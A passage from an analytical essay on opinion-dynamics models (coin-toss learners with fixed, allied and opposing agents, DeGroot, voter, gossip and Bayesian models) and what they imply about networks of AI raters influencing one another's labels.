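Mathematically, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that records the links among the learners and each learner's total number of neighbours. It always lies between the lowest and the highest share of fixed neighbours that any learner has, here 0 and 0.5. Horstman and colleagues find that it is close to f in large, dense networks with a low fixed share, where f can replace it in the formula. In other networks, the difference between it and f depends on the network's shape.

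### How many fixed agents capture a network

The next table shows results for a complete network of 100 agents, with a true bias of 0.6 and μ = 0.25. All figures are calculated from the formula, not simulated.

| Fixed opinion | KL divergence | Tosses to reach 100:1 without neighbours | Fixed share needed for capture | Fixed agents needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | about 900 | 0.02 | 3 |
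| 0.5 | 0.020 | about 230 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | about 57 | 0.31 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | about 24 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 0.382 | about 12 | impossible | none |

Doubling the fixed agents' error roughly quadruples the share of them needed for capture. Three agents fixed on 0.55 are enough to capture the learners, and one is enough in a network of 50 or fewer. But 99 agents fixed on 0.2 could not make the one remaining learner settle, because the coin tosses kept providing too much evidence against that value.

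Fixed agents can therefore make a network settle on a small error far more easily than on a large one. Once the learners' belief in the truth is small, the fixed agents push it down equally strongly whatever falsehood they hold, but the evidence against a small error is weak. Horstman and colleagues instead contrast disrupting a network, which takes only one fixed agent, with teaching it a falsehood, which takes many. For an error as small as 0.05, the two numbers are nearly equal.

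However, the learners settle slowly on a falsehood that is close to the truth. With three agents fixed on 0.55, belief in the truth shrinks by an average of only 0.25% per toss, while a single toss can change it by about 10% in either direction. The learners would typically need well over a thousand tosses to settle. With two such agents, the formula predicts wavering, but only by a thin margin, so the learners could spend very long periods close to the falsehood. Over any realistic number of tosses, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart.

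It is also less harmful if only a yes-or-no verdict matters. Learners who settle on 0.55 still say, correctly, that the coin favours heads. The nearest value on the grid that reverses this verdict is 0.45, and fixed agents with that opinion need a share of about 18% to make the learners settle on it. Fixed agents can most easily reverse borderline verdicts. If the true bias were 0.55, a share of 8% would be enough to make the learners settle on 0.45.

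The share of fixed agents needed to capture the learners also depends on the peer weight, μ. For small errors, that share is roughly the divergence divided by μ, so learners who give their neighbours half as much weight can withstand about twice as many fixed agents. At μ = 0.1, agents fixed on 0.4 must make up 78% of the network to capture the learners, instead of 31%. At μ = 0.49, near the model's upper limit, they need to make up only 16%.

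From that last case, Horstman and colleagues conclude that about 15% of a network must be fixed before the learners settle on a falsehood, even when fixed agents are at their most influential. That figure applies to the one error they tested, a fixed opinion of 0.4 against a truth of 0.6. By their formula, with the same peer weight, the threshold would be only about 1% for agents fixed on 0.55 and 36% for agents fixed on 0.3, so 15% is not a safe level for fixed raters in general.

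The derivation doesn't depend on coins, so it also applies to other kinds of evidence. For example, the automatic check from the first section passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. When the answer is correct, one run of the check has a divergence of 0.79. The right side of the condition can't exceed 0.69, its value when μ = 0.5 and all of a learner's neighbours are fixed. If learning raters in this model saw a fresh, independent check of that quality before every exchange of labels, no number of fixed raters could capture them. With one such check for every ten exchanges, the evidence per exchange falls to 0.079, and at μ = 0.25 a fixed share of about 30% would be enough to capture them. Rerunning the check on the same answer would not help if it always gave the same result.

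### Does the threshold match the simulations?

For a fixed opinion of 0.3, the formula gives 0.70 as the share at which wavering changes to capture. This is the middle of the transition in Bu and Melatos's simulations, which runs from about 0.6 to 0.8. They ran 100 simulations at every fixed share from 0.01 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01.

We would expect a wide transition from runs of 10,000 tosses. With 70 fixed agents, belief in the truth shrinks by about 0.25% per toss on average, but a single toss can double it or nearly halve it. With swings that large, the trend would take tens of thousands of tosses to show clearly. The slow recoveries at 0.6 also lengthen the dwell intervals before true capture begins.

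Even the levelling-off of dwell times above 0.8 is weak evidence of where the threshold lies. Bu and Melatos attribute it to the length of the run, which no interval can exceed. Their simulations support the formula, but would support any threshold between about 0.6 and 0.8 nearly as well.

Horstman and colleagues ran a more direct test on Barabási–Albert networks. Each new member of such a network links to a set number, m, of existing members and is more likely to link to those that already have many links, so a few members end up very well connected. They chose the fixed agents at random and kept the true bias at 0.6 and the fixed opinion at 0.4 throughout.

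| What they varied | Range | What they held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 10 to 100 agents | m = 5, fixed share 0.2 |
| Links per new member (m) | 5 to 15 | 100 agents, fixed share 0.2 |
| Fixed share | 0.01 to 0.3 | 100 agents, m = 5 |

For each setting, the simulations generated 100 networks and used ten peer weights between 0.1 and 0.49. Each network went through 1,000 different sequences of 1,000 tosses, with the learners' starting belief in the falsehood between 0.1 and 0.9. A network counted as having settled on the falsehood if, at the end of a run, even the learner who disagreed most with the fixed agents had no more than 5% of its belief on the truth.

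The learners settled on the falsehood in most toss sequences when the formula predicted capture, but mostly did not when it predicted wavering. This held as the network size, number of links and share of evaluators with fixed opinions changed.

One example shows that changing only the peer weight, μ, can determine whether the learners settle on the falsehood. Each run used a network of 100 with a fixed share of 0.2 and the same links, starting opinions and coin tosses. At a μ of 0.42, the learners settled on the falsehood after about 200 tosses. At 0.36, the network was at the boundary. At 0.3, the learners wavered, though they agreed with the fixed agents between about toss 800 and toss 900.

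The test covers only part of the formula, though. The simulated learners considered only two values, so the runs could not check the reduction from 21 values to two. More importantly, the coin and the fixed opinion never changed, so the test varied only the right side of the condition. The left side, which implies that small errors capture learners more easily, is supported only by the derivation and the rough agreement with Bu and Melatos at 0.3. I still expect that conclusion to hold, because the mathematics is simple and the divergence is a standard measure of how quickly evidence accumulates. A run with three agents fixed on 0.55 would be an easy way to test it.

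### A table that contradicts the formula

One set of reported results does not fit. A summary table in Horstman and colleagues' 2025 preprint covers small and large networks, with few and many links, at fixed shares of 0.02 and 0.30 and a stated peer weight of 0.25. At a share of 0.30, the table lists the learners as settling on the falsehood in 99% to 100% of the networks.

At that peer weight, capture by agents fixed on 0.4 requires λp to exceed 0.31. Elsewhere, the preprint reports an average λp of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.029, for networks of 100 agents with m = 5 and a fixed share of 0.30. Fewer than one in ten of these networks should exceed the threshold, and in a typical network, belief in the truth should grow by about 1% per toss. Even a complete network of 100 agents has a λp of 0.303, just below the threshold. The formula therefore predicts wavering in most of the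 cases that the table lists as capture.

A wrong peer weight in the caption could explain the conflict. If μ were 0.49, the threshold would drop to about 0.16, and practically all these networks would exceed it. This is only a guess, but the simulation code is public, so rerunning the four cases would settle it. Until someone does, the table is not evidence that 30% of fixed agents can capture a network at μ = 0.25.

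## How much does the shape of the network matter in theory?

In a network of allies, the shape affects λp, the rate at which fixed agents reduce the learners' belief in the truth, and has no other effect on whether the learners waver or are captured. If the fixed agents are placed at random, making the network larger or denser hardly changes that rate. Putting one fixed agent in a well-chosen position can change it by a factor of about 80. Links between opponents can make learners waver even when no agent is fixed.

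### Size and density

In a sparse network, the bounds on λp (the lowest and highest share of fixed neighbours that any learner has) can be far apart, because a single learner without fixed neighbours makes the lower bound zero. Horstman and colleagues therefore measured λp directly in 10,000 random Barabási–Albert networks for each setting. The table shows their results for a fixed share of 0.2. The last column, calculated from the instability condition, gives the peer weight above which agents fixed on 0.4 capture an average network when the truth is 0.6.

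| Agents | Links per new member | Mean λp | Standard deviation | Peer weight needed for capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.064 | 0.37 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.037 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.026 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.39 |

Making the network ten times larger lowers the mean by only 0.03. The mean stops falling beyond 100 agents and is still 0.18 in networks of 1,000 to 10,000. Tripling the number of links per new member raises it by 0.02. Raising the fixed share from 0.2 to 0.3 increases λp from 0.18 to 0.27, which lowers the peer weight needed for capture from 0.43 to 0.29. At a fixed share of 0.1, no peer weight that the model allows would be enough for capture. In these tests, structure matters much less than the fixed share and the peer weight.

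Horstman and colleagues advise anyone who wants to teach a falsehood with little effort to target small, densely connected networks. Targeting such networks helps, but only slightly.

The standard deviations matter more in small networks. With two fixed agents among ten, λp is about 0.15 at one standard deviation below the mean and 0.27 at one above. Capture is impossible at any permitted peer weight in the first case, but requires a peer weight of only 0.28 in the second. The number of fixed agents is the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from who is linked to whom.

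### Placement

Deliberate placement can have a far larger effect than the one seen in these random networks. The figures below come from the formula, not from simulations, and are for 11 agents, one of them fixed, with a true bias of 0.6 and a peer weight of 0.25.

| Network | Position of the fixed agent | λp | Largest error that captures the learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Centre | 1 | 0.25 instead of 0.6 |
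| Complete | Anywhere | 0.10 | 0.5 instead of 0.6 |
| Star | Edge | 0.051 | 0.55 instead of 0.6 |
| Line | One end | 0.012 | None on the model's grid |

A fixed agent at the centre of a star is every learner's only neighbour. Nobody else can restore the learners' belief in the truth, so this one agent in 11 can convince them of a gross error. At the end of a line, the same agent directly influences only one learner, and the other nine keep passing belief in the truth back towards that learner. A judge whose labels train many other raters, as GPT-4's labels trained several open judges, is more like the centre of a star than a randomly chosen member of a network.

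To test the effect of placement, Bu and Melatos built one Barabási–Albert network of ten agents and moved a single fixed agent through all ten positions, using the same coin tosses each time. The positions had between three and eight links. The more links the fixed agent had, the less time the learners spent with at least 90% of their belief on the truth. The test used only one network and one sequence of tosses, but the result agrees with the formula. Horstman and colleagues describe how best to place several fixed agents as an open problem.

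### Learners at different distances

In a complete network, the learners' beliefs waver but match one another. Bu and Melatos found that they no longer match in a sparse network of 100 agents, where each new member joined with three links. The single fixed agent had 23 neighbours, while 62 learners were two steps away from it and 14 were three steps away. At any moment, the learners' average beliefs typically ranged from 0.35 to 0.6. These averages rose and fell together because everyone saw the same coin tosses, but they never became equal.

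Learners further from the fixed agent were more confident of the truth, but distance explains only part of the variation. Among the fixed agent's direct neighbours, the time spent close to the truth differed by up to 5,890 steps in runs of 10,000. A neighbour with three links gives the fixed agent a third of its attention, while one with 20 links gives it a twentieth.

In sparse networks, some learners can also look captured at a much lower fixed share than it takes to capture the whole network. In a complete network, a learner stays in one state for practically an entire run only when the fixed share reaches about 0.7. In networks with three links per new member, Bu and Melatos saw this at a share of only 0.06, among learners next to more than one fixed agent. These learners probably had only fixed neighbours, which would cut each of them off from all other learners and make it a network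 of its own with a λp of 1. That would make the result consistent with the rule that connected learners settle together or not at all.

### Influence that runs one way

Learners in the coin model always influence each other in both directions. Salami, Ying and Sayed dropped that assumption in *Diffusion Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*. In a weakly connected network, at least one group sends its opinions to another and never receives anything back, even indirectly. The senders are ordinary learners who observe evidence and correctly answer their own question. The receivers may face a different question, to which the senders' answer is wrong.

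The learners update in the same two steps as in the coin model, but each has its own observations. Salami and colleagues prove that if the receivers' observations cannot rule out the senders' answers, the receivers end up believing a mixture of only those answers. The links alone determine the proportions of that mixture.

Their example has two groups of senders, which have settled on different answers, and three receivers, here called A, B and C. Receiver A gives 30% of its weight to the first group, 30% to the second, 20% to itself and 10% to each of the other receivers. B listens only to the receivers, with 30% on A, 50% on itself and 20% on C. C gives 40% to the first group, 20% to A, 30% to B and 10% to itself. If a, b and c are their final beliefs in the first group's answer, averaging must leave each of them unchanged:

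a = 0.3 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.1c

b = 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.2c

c = 0.4 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c

The solution is a = 0.55, b = 0.65 and c = 0.78, and the simulated beliefs converged to these values. The senders determine B's opinion as completely as they determine A's, although B never hears from them directly. The receivers also disagree permanently, even without any antagonism between them.

A fixed agent is the simplest case of a sender, as Salami, Ying and Sayed (2016) note in *Social Learning over Weakly-Connected Graphs*, the longer version of the paper. But a sender can also respond correctly to its own evidence and still mislead the receivers, provided that no information from them reaches it. One-way influence can also help. If all the senders' answers happen to be true for the receivers too, then by the same theorem the receivers reach the truth, even though their own observations could not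 have led them there.

The result depends on the receivers having no evidence against the senders. When they have some, the senders lose full control, but the receivers' beliefs keep wavering, much as they do in the coin model, and no longer approach any fixed mixture. Salami and colleagues show that receivers can become steadier by giving each new observation less weight. With a small enough weight, their beliefs stay close to the mixture that the senders dictate. This steadiness is of little use to anyone who wants accurate labels, because it comes from nearly ignoring the evidence that contradicts the senders.

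In the model of *Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* (2019), a receiver adopts one sending group's opinion if that group has enough influence, which depends on the group's size and its links to the receivers. If there are two groups and neither dominates, the receiver can settle on an opinion that no sender holds.

### Opponents

When two opponents differ in how strongly they believe in a value, the second step of the update rule widens the gap. This can push a belief below zero, in which case the model sets it to zero. Opponents can therefore lose all belief in the truth within a few tosses, and no later evidence can restore that belief.

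Low and Melatos call this being locked out, and they trace it in a pair of opponents. An early run of heads made both members favour high values, but the first was more confident of them because it had started higher. By the seventh toss, the first had lost all belief in values of 0.65 and below, and the second in values above 0.65. Their beliefs no longer overlapped, so neither influenced the other from then on. The first settled after 256 tosses on 0.7, the closest value to the true 0.6 that it still considered possible. The second settled on 0.6 after 1,432 tosses.

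The divergence explains why the mistaken member settled faster. To settle on 0.6, a learner has to rule out 0.55 and 0.65, and an average toss counts against either of them by only about 0.005 in log odds. To settle on 0.7, the locked-out learner has to rule out 0.75, and an average toss favours 0.7 over 0.75 by about 0.03, six times as much. Across the simulated pairs, the correct member took 1,300 tosses on average and the mistaken one 222, also a ratio of about six, so settling quickly and confidently is no sign that a learner in these networks is right.

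Larger networks of opponents also settle, but on scattered values. In one of Bu and Melatos's runs, 99 learners and one agent fixed on 0.3 all opposed each other, and after 221 tosses the learners had settled on values from 0.4 to 0.75. Across 1,000 runs of a complete network, about 14% of the learners settled on the true value, with or without that fixed agent. The figure fell to 11% when the fixed agent believed the truth, because its opponents moved away from it. The learners settled at every share of fixed agents that Bu and Melatos tried, up to 99%.

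How much sooner mistaken learners settle than correct ones depends on the network's density. In a complete network, the medians are nearly equal, at 60 tosses for correct learners and 57 for mistaken ones. In a sparse network without a fixed agent, Bu and Melatos report medians of 715 and 92. Those two medians call for some caution, because the counts for that network cover only about 59,000 of the 100,000 learners that 1,000 runs should produce. The gap itself looks reliable, since Low and Melatos's earlier runs, which account for all 100,000, give medians of 1,150 and 146. In those earlier runs, 24% of the learners were right.

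The pattern of links also matters less than their number here. Low and Melatos found no noticeable difference between Barabási–Albert networks and Erdős–Rényi networks, which place the same number of links at random. On square grids, which had fewer links, about six more learners in every hundred found the truth.

### The unbalanced triad

Mixing allies and opponents produces wavering even when no agent has a fixed opinion. The smallest example is a triad in which one agent, the mediator, is allied with two agents who oppose each other.

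In Low and Melatos's worked case, one opponent settled on 0.7 after 240 tosses, and the other settled on the true value, 0.6, after 1,117. The mediator's belief stayed divided between 0.6 and 0.7 throughout, and the value it favoured usually changed within five tosses.

It may seem that the mediator should bring the other two together. A calculation shows why it can't. Suppose the mediator has 60% of its belief on 0.6 and 40% on 0.7. The opponent who has settled on 0.7 has no belief in 0.6. The mediator pulls that belief up in proportion to 0.6, while the other opponent, who is certain of 0.6, pushes it down in proportion to 1. With a peer weight of 0.25, the new belief in 0.6 would be

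0 + 0.25 × (0.6 − 1) / 2 = −0.05

which the model replaces with zero. The push always beats the pull, because a divided mediator is less confident of either value than the opponent who is certain of it.

The two opponents have in effect become fixed agents who disagree. At every step the mediator moves a quarter of the way towards the midpoint between their opinions, and the next toss shifts its belief again. Under the update rule, its belief in 0.7 stays between about 32% (after a long run of tails) and 61% (after a long run of heads). These swings are smaller than the near-complete ones that a single fixed agent can cause.

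Low and Melatos ran 100,000 simulations of each of the four possible triads. The one with a mediator wavered every time, and the other three always settled.

The result fits structural balance theory, which social psychologists developed to describe consistent patterns of friendship and hostility. Each alliance has a value of +1 and each antagonism a value of −1. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the classical version, a triad is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive. The mediator's triad has a product of −1, so it is unbalanced. Three mutual opponents also have a product of −1, yet they settle in the simulations. A later version of the theory handles this case better by calling a network weakly balanced if its members divide into more than two groups, with no antagonism inside a group and no alliance between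 groups. Three mutual opponents meet this definition because each is a group of one.

Balance also predicts fairly well which larger networks fail to settle. Low and Melatos simulated 1,000 Barabási–Albert networks of each type, with 100 learners and no fixed agents. At least one learner failed to settle in 2% of the networks that divided into two groups, 28% of those that divided into more, and 100% of the unbalanced ones. In the unbalanced networks, an average of 65 of the 100 learners failed to settle. But on square grids, only about half of the networks with two groups settled, compared with about 90% of those with more. Vaccario and colleagues similarly conclude from research on real networks that the evidence for balance is strongest for triads and weakest for whole systems.

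The theory does not account for outside evidence, so it misses the effect of fixed agents. For example, a network of allies is perfectly balanced, but a single fixed agent who is wrong makes the other agents' opinions waver.

### Can wavering reveal a fixed rater?

You can't tell whether a network contains a fixed rater just by seeing its opinions waver or settle. The unbalanced triad wavers without one. Opponents settle when fixed raters are present, and a network of allies settles once enough fixed raters have captured it.

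A learner can hold one opinion for thousands of tosses without having settled. Bu and Melatos simulated a triad in which a fixed agent and its ally both opposed a third agent. This triad is balanced and always settles when nobody is fixed. In one run, the ally adopted the fixed agent's false opinion by toss 7 and kept it until toss 6,100, when six heads in a row started a long period of wavering. The usual test for settling requires 99 steady tosses, so it would have counted the ally as settled thousands of tosses before the wavering began.

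A fixed agent can also make another member more accurate. When Bu and Melatos replaced one of the two opponents in the unbalanced triad with an agent fixed on 0.3, the other opponent settled on the truth. In their comparison run, which had no fixed agent, the same member ended up with a wrong value. The fixed agent had no belief in the true value, so it could not drive its opponent away from that value. The mediator wavered in both runs.

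An observer who sees only the learners' opinions therefore has a difficult problem. *Learning Graph Influence from Social Interactions* (2020) formulates a version of it for one-way networks, in which the observer must identify the most influential senders from the receivers' changing beliefs without seeing the senders' own. But people who run AI raters can usually test for a fixed opinion directly, by showing each rater strong evidence against its verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

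### What an opponent link would mean for AI raters

In an opponent link, a rater becomes less inclined to give a label because another rater gave it. Training could produce this. A developer might reward a rater for disagreeing with an existing judge, to make the panel more varied, or might use one rater's preferred answers as examples of what another should reject. A prompt telling a rater to look for faults in another rater's verdict could have a similar effect. Going by the model, two raters that influenced each other this way would settle on different answers, and the quicker one would probably be wrong.

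An opponent link exists only when one rater regularly moves away from another's labels. Two judges with different biases may disagree on thousands of items, but there is no link between them if neither responds to the other's labels. Discounting a source that seems unreliable is not enough either, because ignoring a label differs from moving away from it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, some judges lowered their rating of an answer after reading the peer messages behind it. That would count as an opponent link only if the peers had favoured the answer and the judges regularly moved against their peers' opinion.

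The lock-out is harder to apply to AI raters because it depends on beliefs of exactly zero, and a language model normally gives every possible verdict at least a small probability. An AI rater that had moved away from a correct label could return to it after seeing enough evidence, so the errors that are permanent for opponents in the coin model would probably be temporary for AI raters.

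## Does the result depend on how the learners learn from one another?

In the coin model, every learner moves towards its neighbours' average opinion after each toss. The most serious objection to the model is that a rational learner would not do this. All the agents watch the same coin, so a neighbour's belief contains no new evidence. It reflects only tosses the learner has already counted and a starting opinion that the simulation drew at random. A fully rational learner who knew this would set its peer weight to zero and settle on the truth, however many fixed agents surrounded it.

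So the averaging step, which is not Bayesian, causes all the disruption. It could still describe real learners well. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar point out that Bayesian learning requires a reliable model of the world, a prior probability for every possible event, and complex conjectures about how everyone else behaves. They find rules of thumb more natural for studying misinformation, but think there is too little empirical evidence to choose among them. The choice matters because, depending on the rule, one fixed agent can have no effect or bring the whole network to its opinion.

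AI raters that read the same answer are much like agents who watch the same coin, except that the agents interpret every toss perfectly and the raters make mistakes. Another rater's label can therefore be useful even though it is based on the same text, if the two raters make different mistakes. A rational AI rater would give its peers some weight, but less weight the more their mistakes overlap.

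### Repeated averaging

The DeGroot model, one of the best-known models of opinion, has an averaging step but no coin flip. In each round, an agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, and the weights never change. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) proved that a single fixed agent brings everyone in this model to its view under two mild conditions. Every learner must influence every other, directly or through other learners, and at least one learner must give the fixed agent some weight, whereas earlier work had assumed that every learner did.

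For example, suppose learner A gives 50% of its weight to itself, 40% to learner B and 10% to a fixed agent. B gives half its weight to itself, half to A and none to the fixed agent. Both learners start at 1 and the fixed opinion is 0. After one round A is at 0.9 and B is still at 1. After two rounds they are at 0.85 and 0.95. From then on both opinions shrink by about 5% per round, and after 100 rounds both are below 0.005. The fixed agent pulls A toward 0 in every round, A pulls B down too, and there is no outside evidence to move them back toward 1.

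AI raters usually pass on a label, not a probability, but this doesn't change the outcome. Abrahamsson and colleagues obtained the same result for agents who show each other only a yes or a no, where the probability that an agent shows a yes equals its current opinion.

A larger network only delays the conversion. In a complete network of 100 agents, if each learner adopts the plain average of its 99 neighbours, the distance to the fixed opinion falls by 1/99 of its current value each round and takes about 68 rounds to halve. Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, showed that the time needed for conversion in such a network grows in proportion to the number of agents. But in the coin model, a larger network makes the learners' lapses rarer for as long as the tosses continue.

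### Copying one neighbour at a time

In the voter model, agents hold one of two opinions and copy random neighbours. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia worked out how one zealot affects an infinite grid of these agents. On a line or a flat grid, the zealot's opinion eventually prevails everywhere. In three or more dimensions, its influence fades with distance. In one of Mobilia's three-dimensional examples, a voter three steps across and one step up from the zealot ends up with an average opinion of about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is an even split.

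The reason is that each voter's opinion can be traced back to the neighbour it copied, then to the neighbour that neighbour copied, and so on, and this trail is a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, a random walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so. On the flat grid this can take extremely long, because halving the chance that the walk has not yet reached the zealot means squaring the elapsed time. Real networks are finite, so in a connected one every trail eventually reaches the zealot and every voter ends up with the zealot's opinion.

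Mobilia's zealot copies its neighbours as the others do, but it also returns spontaneously to its favourite opinion from time to time, so its opinion is biased rather than fixed. *Commitment versus persuasion in the three-party constrained voter model* (2012) notes this difference, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) confirms that the first zealots in the voter model were only biased. The difference matters for AI raters because their biases are usually tendencies, and in a finite network without outside evidence, a persistent tendency in one member would be enough to convert the rest.

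*On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies networks in which some voters on each side never change their opinion. In a complete network, the average opinion matches the balance among these fixed voters, so if one side has three times as many as the other, the average split is 75% to 25%. When there are few fixed voters, the split swings widely around this average. With one on each side, every possible split is equally likely in the long run, so 90% support for an opinion is as likely as 50%.

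The size of the swings depends on the number of fixed voters and hardly at all on their share of the network. According to the formula from Mobilia and colleagues, 51 fixed voters on each side would keep the split within about five percentage points of even roughly two-thirds of the time, whether the network has a thousand members or a million.

### Meeting in random pairs

In gossip models, a learner meets one random neighbour at a time and moves part of the way towards that neighbour's opinion. *Opinion fluctuations and persistent disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2011) proves that learners who hear from fixed agents with different opinions, directly or through others, never settle or reach a lasting consensus. If all the fixed agents share one opinion, the learners converge to it, as they do under repeated averaging.

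One of the paper's examples has four agents in a line. The agents at the ends are fixed on 0 and 1, and the two learners between them move halfway towards whichever neighbour they meet. The learners' opinions fluctuate for ever, but over time the one next to 0 averages a third and the other averages two-thirds. If they instead averaged both neighbours in every round, they would settle on exactly those values. So the fixed agents' disagreement determines the averages, and the random order of the meetings keeps the opinions moving.

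This also helps explain why the coin model wavers with only one fixed agent. The tosses supply the randomness, and because they favour the truth, they act as a second fixed agent who disagrees with the first.

In a large gossip network, the learners' average opinion can stay nearly constant while each learner's opinion keeps fluctuating. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this happens when opinions mix quickly through the network and the fixed agents have enough links to the learners. The learners then fluctuate almost independently, so their movements cancel in the average. In the coin model on a complete network, the learners waver together, so polling all 99 gives no steadier an answer than asking one. A panel's majority vote would likewise be steadier than a single member's vote only if the members wavered at different times. Even then, in a gossip network, the vote would stay near a mixture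 of the fixed opinions, which need not be close to the truth.

### Learners who keep part of their first opinion

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, agents remain partly attached to their first opinion. Ghaderi and Srikant analyse a version with this rule:

new opinion = [sum of neighbours' opinions + K × own first opinion] / [number of neighbours + K]

K measures how attached an agent is to its first opinion. An agent with K = 0 only averages its neighbours' opinions, an agent with K = 1 gives its first opinion as much weight as one neighbour, and an agent with infinite K never changes its opinion. Ghaderi and Srikant prove that everyone's final opinion is a weighted average of the first opinions of the agents with K above 0. If only one agent in a connected network has K above 0, however small, the whole network ends up with that agent's first opinion.

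If all the learners are attached to their first opinions, a fixed agent can't convert them completely. In a complete network where every learner starts at 1 and one agent is fixed on 0, every learner ends at K / (K + 1). That is 0.5 when K = 1 and about 0.91 when K = 10. The size of the network makes no difference. In each round, a learner counts the fixed agent's opinion once and its own first opinion K times, and the other learners don't move it because they share its current opinion.

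Attachment preserves a rater's first judgement of an item, whether the rater made it carefully before seeing any other labels or made it carelessly. Since the model contains no later evidence, only neighbours who began with better opinions can correct a mistaken first judgement.

### Learning the truth and then forgetting it

*Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) gives each learner its own tosses, so its neighbours have evidence that it lacks. This makes listening to peers useful, whereas it is pointless in the coin model. The learners find the truth at first, but the fixed agents' opinions still prevail in the end.

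Each learner keeps tallies of heads and tails, and estimates the coin's bias as the heads tally divided by the total. In each round it adds its own toss and then moves both tallies part of the way towards its neighbours' averages. The fixed agents promote the belief that the coin never lands heads by always reporting zero heads and a tally of tails that grows every round.

A simple case shows how the forgetting comes about. Let fixed agents make up a share b of every learner's neighbours, and let μ again be the peer weight. Ignoring the starting tallies, the average heads tally H changes by

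new H = (1 − μb) · H + (1 − μ) · θ₀

Fresh heads add the same amount in each round, while the fixed agents remove a constant fraction of what is already there. The heads tally therefore levels off. The total keeps growing, because the fixed agents report more and more tails, and the estimate falls towards zero. After T rounds it is approximately

θ₀ · (1 − e^(−μbT)) / (μbT)

The estimates below are for a true bias of 0.6, a peer weight of 0.25 and fixed agents making up 1% of each learner's neighbours.

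| Rounds | Learners' average estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

After about 150 rounds, the learners wrongly conclude that the coin favours tails.

Vial and Subramanian prove that the same pattern holds in large random networks, where b is the fixed agents' average share of the links that learners listen to. A typical learner is close to the truth after far fewer than 1/b rounds and close to the fixed opinion after far more. An experiment that stopped early could therefore find accurate learners and miss the later drop in accuracy. The proof covers only periods too short for opinions from most of the network to reach any given learner.

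Learners that keep tallies differ from those in the coin model in how much a late toss affects them. The thousandth toss changes a tally-keeping learner's estimate by roughly a thousandth, but the fixed agents' pull does not weaken. In the coin model, each toss multiplies the odds by the same factor however many came before it, so the learners can always recover unless there are enough fixed agents to capture them. The bell-curve model of Chen and colleagues, in which a fixed agent causes a constant average bias, falls between the two.

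The forgetting also depends on the fixed agents claiming more evidence every round. If they reported the same tally each time, then by the same arithmetic the learners would be at 0.45 in the long run for a tally of 100 tails, and at 0.598, almost exactly right, for a tally of one. Under this rule, a fixed rater that only repeats its verdict would do far less harm than one whose apparent experience grows with each repetition.

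Vial and Subramanian also found that a limited number of fixed agents are best attached to learners whom many others follow but who follow few others. A fixed agent then makes up a large part of an influential learner's input. Among AI raters, such a learner would be a judge that learned from only one or two sources and whose labels train many other models.

### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner who knows which agents are fixed ignores them, because a fixed agent gives the same label whether or not the label is true. Seeing that label therefore doesn't change the learner's odds.

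Finding the truth is harder if the learner knows how many raters are fixed but not which. Suppose 10% of raters call every answer correct, and the rest judge independently and are right 80% of the time. A correct answer then receives the label "correct" from 82% of raters (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and an incorrect answer receives it from 28% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2). Each "correct" label multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 2.9, instead of by 4 if no rater were fixed. Each "incorrect" label still divides the odds by 4, because fixed raters never give it. With enough labels, the learner can tell 82% from 28% and finds the truth.

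Even a learner that doesn't know fixed raters exist would usually judge the answers correctly here. It would expect about 80% of the labels to be "correct" for a correct answer and about 20% for an incorrect one, and 28% is much closer to 20%. The fixed raters would mislead it about incorrect answers only if they made up more than 37.5% of all raters, because "correct" would then be the majority label for those answers too.

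The calculation assumes that the honest raters judge independently. In practice they may have seen each other's labels, and a Bayesian learner has to allow for this. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008) studied agents who decide one after another, each with one private signal and a view of some earlier agents' decisions. The probability of a correct decision approaches certainty if private signals can be arbitrarily strong and no finite group remains the only source of information for infinitely many later agents. A few agents whom everyone observes may slow learning but do not stop it, because Bayesian learners recognise that many others have copied those few and adjust for it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, such a group can prevent learning altogether when agents follow rules of thumb.

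*Appendix B* to that paper contains an example of how far this adjustment can go. Agent 1 decides alone and is right 75% of the time. Agents 2 to 7 each see agent 1's decision and have a private signal of their own. Each of them is right with probability 15/16 if agent 1 was right and 7/16 if it was wrong. Agent 8 sees all seven decisions, of which agents 1 to 4 chose 0 and agents 5 to 7 chose 1. The odds of 1 against 0 are

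[1/4 × (9/16)³ × (7/16)³] / [3/4 × (15/16)³ × (1/16)³] = 24.7

so agent 8 should be 96% sure that the answer is 1, although the majority chose 0. Three agents defied a decision that is usually right, and they would hardly have done so without strong evidence against it. If agent 1 had also chosen 1, the majority would have favoured 1, and agent 8's belief in 1 should have been only 4%. Neither averaging nor a majority vote could produce this reversal.

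Bayesian learners can still fail without any fixed agents. Acemoglu and colleagues show that learning breaks down in the most common kinds of network if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. In what economists call herding, agents begin to copy earlier decisions regardless of their own signals, and new evidence stops entering the network. Learning can still succeed if some agents, at random, decide without looking at anyone else. These agents can become increasingly rare, as long as they never stop appearing.

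### When Bayesian learners misjudge the others

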